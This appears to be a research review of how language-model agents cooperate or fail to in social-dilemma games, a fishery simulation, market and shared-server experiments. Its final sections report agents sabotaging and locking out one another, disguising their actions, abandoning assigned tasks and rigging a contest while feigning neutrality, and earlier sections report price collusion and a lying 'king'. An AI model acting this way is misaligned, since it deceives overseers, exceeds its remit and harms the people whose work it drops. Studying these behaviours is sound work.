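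The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the payoff settings in each game.

| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
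| Assurance, a kind of Stag Hunt | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, so less volunteering doesn't necessarily hurt the group. In the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, less cooperation always lowers the group's total payoff.

Most of the fall in cooperation came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards, so reinforcement learning can't be its main cause. When models were given a history of 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the later stage, compared with 1 for the base models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may respond to one another's defections and then fail to restore cooperation.

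The base models' higher cooperation rates may reflect near-random choice rather than a cooperative habit. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated about 54 per cent of the time whether the benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models starting to respond to the payoffs.

Comparisons between finished models support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence about the cause. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated too much to maximise its payoff, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning models that free-ride in public goods games. Reasoning models usually get extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable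 answers, but they also differ from other models in many ways.

More reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven stages, and a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions made the model more cooperative. Another family, DeepSeekMath, ends with reinforcement learning on mathematics. This comes closest to training without co-players, but the averages combine DeepSeekMath with models trained on human preferences. A cleaner test would be to train one model further on mathematics alone and compare its play before and after.

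## Language-model agents that are told to pursue a goal

The models that became greedy in the splitting games were trained on their own returns. More often, researchers describe a game in the prompt of an already trained language model and let it play. Its returns don't change its parameters, so its behaviour reflects its earlier training, the prompt and the setting. In some of the best-known studies, the prompt states no goal, and the agent has to infer one from the rules.

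### The GovSim fishery

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim to test whether language-model agents could sustain a shared resource. One of its scenarios is the twelve-month fishery. Each month, the five agents choose their catches in private, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The fishery collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons. The other two scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. The prompts explain the rules without encouraging restraint or greed.

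The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of 600 tons, the amount it gets by taking 50 tons every month. Each model played five runs of each scenario, with these averages for six of the models:

| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% | 0.91 |
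| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 52% | 0.94 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 30% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 0.91 |

Claude 3 Haiku used up the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 0.91 for equality.

Much of the failure came from the models' inability to work out a sustainable catch. When they had to choose a catch without any discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Discussion partly made up for this inability, because the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Without discussion, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more.

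Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which added four months to the average survival time. But the prompt also stated the sustainable limit for the current stock, so the improvement may have come from being given that limit as much as from the moral reasoning. Bharadwaj and colleagues later built a similar idea into a learning rule called Kant-Q, which looks for the policy an agent would want everyone to follow. Ordinary Q-learners had emptied this lake in the first month, but agents trained with Kant-Q took 10 tons each and kept it full all year.

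The selfish newcomer described earlier cut back in one run after talking with the others. But on average, the survival rate was 33 per cent with a newcomer and 53 per cent without one, and equality was 0.72 compared with 0.94. The newcomer also missed the first three months, which may account for part of the inequality.

### How newer models fare

Newer models often do better, but the games have also changed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of up to $120 that doubles after each round. When all four had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two of five. GPT-4o also survived every run, but it had survived only about half of its runs in GovSim. An easier game therefore probably explains part of the improvement.

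Borah's game is easier because agents also benefit from what they leave behind. In GovSim, an agent earns only what it catches. In Borah's game, each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore adds 1 to an agent's payoff and removes 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25 in that round.

In this game too, agents can keep the pool going without fully cooperating. If each agent takes $15 a round, the pool stays full and the group earns 960 over the game, compared with 1,440 if nobody takes anything. The group of Llama-3.3-70B agents earned 920 in every run, which is what they would get by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and the maximum of $30 in the last. The prompt included the number of rounds remaining, so the agents could have known when to take more.

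*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds a survival requirement to GovSim's lake game. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and permanently leaves the game if its catch and savings can't cover that. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each. The lake lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent left in 72.5 per cent of runs, but all the agents survived that long in only 52.5 per cent.

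Models still do badly if they can't talk. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without discussion, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted about 3 of the 12 rounds on average. The paper also tested three prompts that had each agent predict what the others would do and respond to that prediction. Two of them did better than ordinary reasoning, although none reached six rounds. Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction backfires because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, but that can't be the whole explanation, given the two improvements.

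The paper's own prompt tells each agent to work out from the situation whether the group has to divide the resource and, if so, to take only its share. With this prompt, the resource lasted about 10 rounds. The model's parameters stayed the same, so a short prompt can matter as much as a new generation of models.

*Draining the Energy Commons* provides further evidence that greed isn't always the cause of overuse. In its benchmark, self-interested agents would have preserved the shared energy reserve under the standard settings, but language-model agents overused it. The paper attributes this to a failure of coordination.

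### Free-riding by reasoning models

In a fishery, overfishing soon hurts the agent that does it, so it may reflect clumsiness rather than selfishness. A public goods game separates the two better, because an agent that contributes nothing always keeps more in that round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* put seven copies of a model in such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the group, so each token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor when all seven agents were in one group.

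Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. An agent counted as a free-rider in any round when it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
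| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. None of the four conventional models in the study free-rode, but neither did o3-mini at medium effort. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, so the evidence for widespread free-riding is strongest for o1-mini, a model from 2024.

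The prompts didn't tell the agents to maximise anything. In its written reasoning, o1-mini took its own payoff as the goal and concluded that it should contribute nothing. All seven agents were copies of the same model, so they had few contributions to exploit and earned less than the GPT-4o group.

The successful groups also maintained cooperation differently from people. In a similar experiment with human players, punishments outnumbered rewards by 1.66 to 1. All the language models gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o gave no punishments. Cooperation that depends on rewards might break down if one member persistently free-rides, but groups made up of copies of one model don't test that.

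### Withholding help that costs nothing

A free-rider benefits by keeping its tokens, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and every task required four pieces. An agent could ask the others for the pieces it lacked. The sender could share a piece without penalty and keep its own copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

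Scripted agents that requested everything they needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows how many tasks each of eight models completed, as a percentage of that total. In the second column, software sent all the requests and the model decided whether to answer them. In the third, the model sent requests and software answered them.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
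|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 reached 95 per cent when software supplied the answers, so it could request information and complete tasks. It reached only 15 per cent when it had to supply the answers itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that models like o3 withheld help, and they found explicit reasons for withholding in the agents' private notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for information.

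The results for o3-mini complicate this interpretation. In normal play, it answered about 95 per cent of requests, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests. If unwillingness were its only problem, automatic requests shouldn't have lowered its score. It may have been bad at handling so many requests at once.

An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent between sending and withholding, so self-interest doesn't explain withholding here. A small incentive does seem to reduce it, since a 10 per cent bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld. Models that struggled with the mechanics instead needed explicit instructions to request, send and submit, which roughly doubled their output.

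### When a longer memory hurts

Repeated play should make cooperation easier, because agents can return favours and punish defection. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. The agents were told to maximise their long-term reward and told that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

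Agents that could see no past rounds often defected. Where memory affected cooperation, agents usually cooperated most when they could see five past rounds or fewer, and less when they could see more. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in only 21 per cent when it could see 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 per cent or higher in the other ten.

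When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length wasn't the main cause of the drop. They suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the prompt for many rounds and encourage more defection. Grim trigger has a similar weakness. The fine-tuned models in *Coopshift* also cooperated less when they saw more history.

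Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on written reasoning about the long-term consequences of choices in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including the three it hadn't trained on. This result supports the idea that looking ahead protects cooperation. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

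### Are more capable models less cooperative?

The wider evidence doesn't support a general rule that capability lowers cooperation, although the results for o1-mini and o3 suggest it. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. The most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the stronger ones. In GovSim, more capable models did better because they could work out the effects of their catches. o3, which did badly at sharing information, preserved Borah's pool in every run with equal power.

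The difference may lie in what each game rewards. In a fishery, an agent that understands how the stock grows can see that overfishing will reduce its own later catch, so better reasoning would favour restraint. In a public goods game, better reasoning would favour free-riding, because contributing immediately reduces an agent's own tokens, while any benefit depends on how the others respond. No study here tests this explanation directly, and it can't account for agents withholding help that they could give without losing anything.

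Comparing the same model at different amounts of reasoning is more informative than comparing different models, because nothing else changes. These comparisons also give mixed results. In the memory experiments, a longer history usually reduced cooperation less when the models answered without reasoning first. But in Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of runs that ended without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

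### Large groups and imitation

Most of these experiments use ten agents or fewer, because every decision requires a call to a language model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided these calls by asking models to write strategies in advance and turn them into programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective-minded strategies for each of three games.

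The researchers then simulated 512 users with AI assistants. Each user had chosen a model and either the selfish or the collective instruction, and users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results were as follows, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0) to the best (100):

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
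|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to avert | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

The payoffs explain part of the difference. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, so it loses a net 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Another reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective-minded agents. Such groups do well, and other users copy them.

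Here, copying partly takes the place of training, because it favours whichever instruction earns more. But even without copying, collective-minded strategies didn't always produce good outcomes. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective-minded strategies achieved about half the possible welfare.

### Leaders and kings

Small changes to how a prompt describes the other agents can alter the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In groups of three, entirely positive relations produced clearly better results than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Positive relations produced better results than no mention of relations for only some models.

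In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to a version of GovSim in which the rate of regrowth varies at random. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group but was not binding. The candidates' prompts gave them different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive. Across all models and group sizes, groups with elected leaders earned 55.4 per cent more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6 per cent longer.

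These gains can't all come from the elections. Groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, while the others included some whose prompts told them to care about the group, and those agents also fished and joined the discussions. The results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents that had instructions to be truthful show how much the leader's attitude mattered:

| Leadership | Group's total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Equality |
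|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, cares about the group | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Groups did better on every measure under a permanent leader that acted in the group's interest than under elected leaders, but a permanent competitive leader was disastrous. Elections are useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which kind of leader they will get. Voters tended to choose well, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But those candidates could still take large catches after losing, which made groups with elected leaders less equal than groups with the permanent leader that acted in the group's interest.

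Leaders in that study could only persuade, whereas Borah gave one agent power over the pool. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three have taken, but has the same $30 limit as they do. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a further version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool. Across eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than when all agents had equal power, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king that could lie.

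Most of these kings also lowered their own earnings. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75 in the pool. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 and ends the game. If it takes $15 instead, it earns 20 and the pool refills, so it can earn 20 every round, or 240 over twelve rounds. GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run with a king, while GPT-5 never did.

In a separate test, six models chose between taking the maximum immediately and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. All scored between 92 and 96 per cent. Most of them still emptied the pool early when they played as kings, so they failed in the game despite understanding the arithmetic.

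### Rules the agents write themselves

Rehm let all five agents make laws instead of putting one in charge. After each catch, an agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program. The law might limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Software tested the proposal and showed its effects before the agents voted. A law that passed took effect automatically and stayed in force.

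When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent with self-government. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.035 before and 0.211 after).

Under fatal scarcity, the same power made almost no difference, with the share going from 0 to 2.5 per cent. In this version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents at 7 units each. To keep all five agents, a group needs enough savings to cover the shortfall. Without them, it has to remove an agent or let one starve.

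The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. In the main experiments, 17 per cent of proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposals for catch limits. Rehm then tested different versions of one expulsion law on the same models. The law won approval 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, although most of them could describe the expulsion in their own words.

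Two changes each raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5 per cent (11 of 40 runs), but with very different effects on fairness. With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups had removed at least one member. When the group began with a shared treasury of 100 units, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents, because they voted to redistribute the money. Rehm's measure counts both outcomes as success because it treats only starvation as failure. Expelling an agent would score very badly on a measure based on the worst-off member.

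### Queues, prices and a shared server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported experiments in settings closer to the work that AI agents do. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

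Anthropic attributes failures like this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a choice that would do little harm if one agent made it can overload a shared resource when every agent does. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different information and come from different companies.

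Similarity can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, but the language models did so almost at once, probably because they already knew about markets and price wars from their training text.

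The most serious conflict took place on a shared server. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Only one version could be in use, so they couldn't all succeed. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as deliberate opponents. Agents disrupted one another's work, locked others out of the server and disguised what they were doing.

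How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent took control by force or didn't end. This counts against the idea that more capable models are always less cooperative. But some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace, so a truce at the end of an episode doesn't rule out earlier harm.

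In some truces, agents also abandoned their instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assigned task. One agent favoured a test because its own version was likely to win, and took care to make its choice look neutral. These contests allocated the server peacefully but not necessarily fairly, and the people who had assigned the losing tasks had no say in them.

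None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic based the server experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but it gave the agents incompatible goals and left them to discover the conflict. The 98 per cent figure for Mythos 5 applies only once that conflict exists. To estimate how often agents fight in practice, researchers would also need to know how often agents receive incompatible instructions on a shared system, and how often a person would step in before the conflict escalated.
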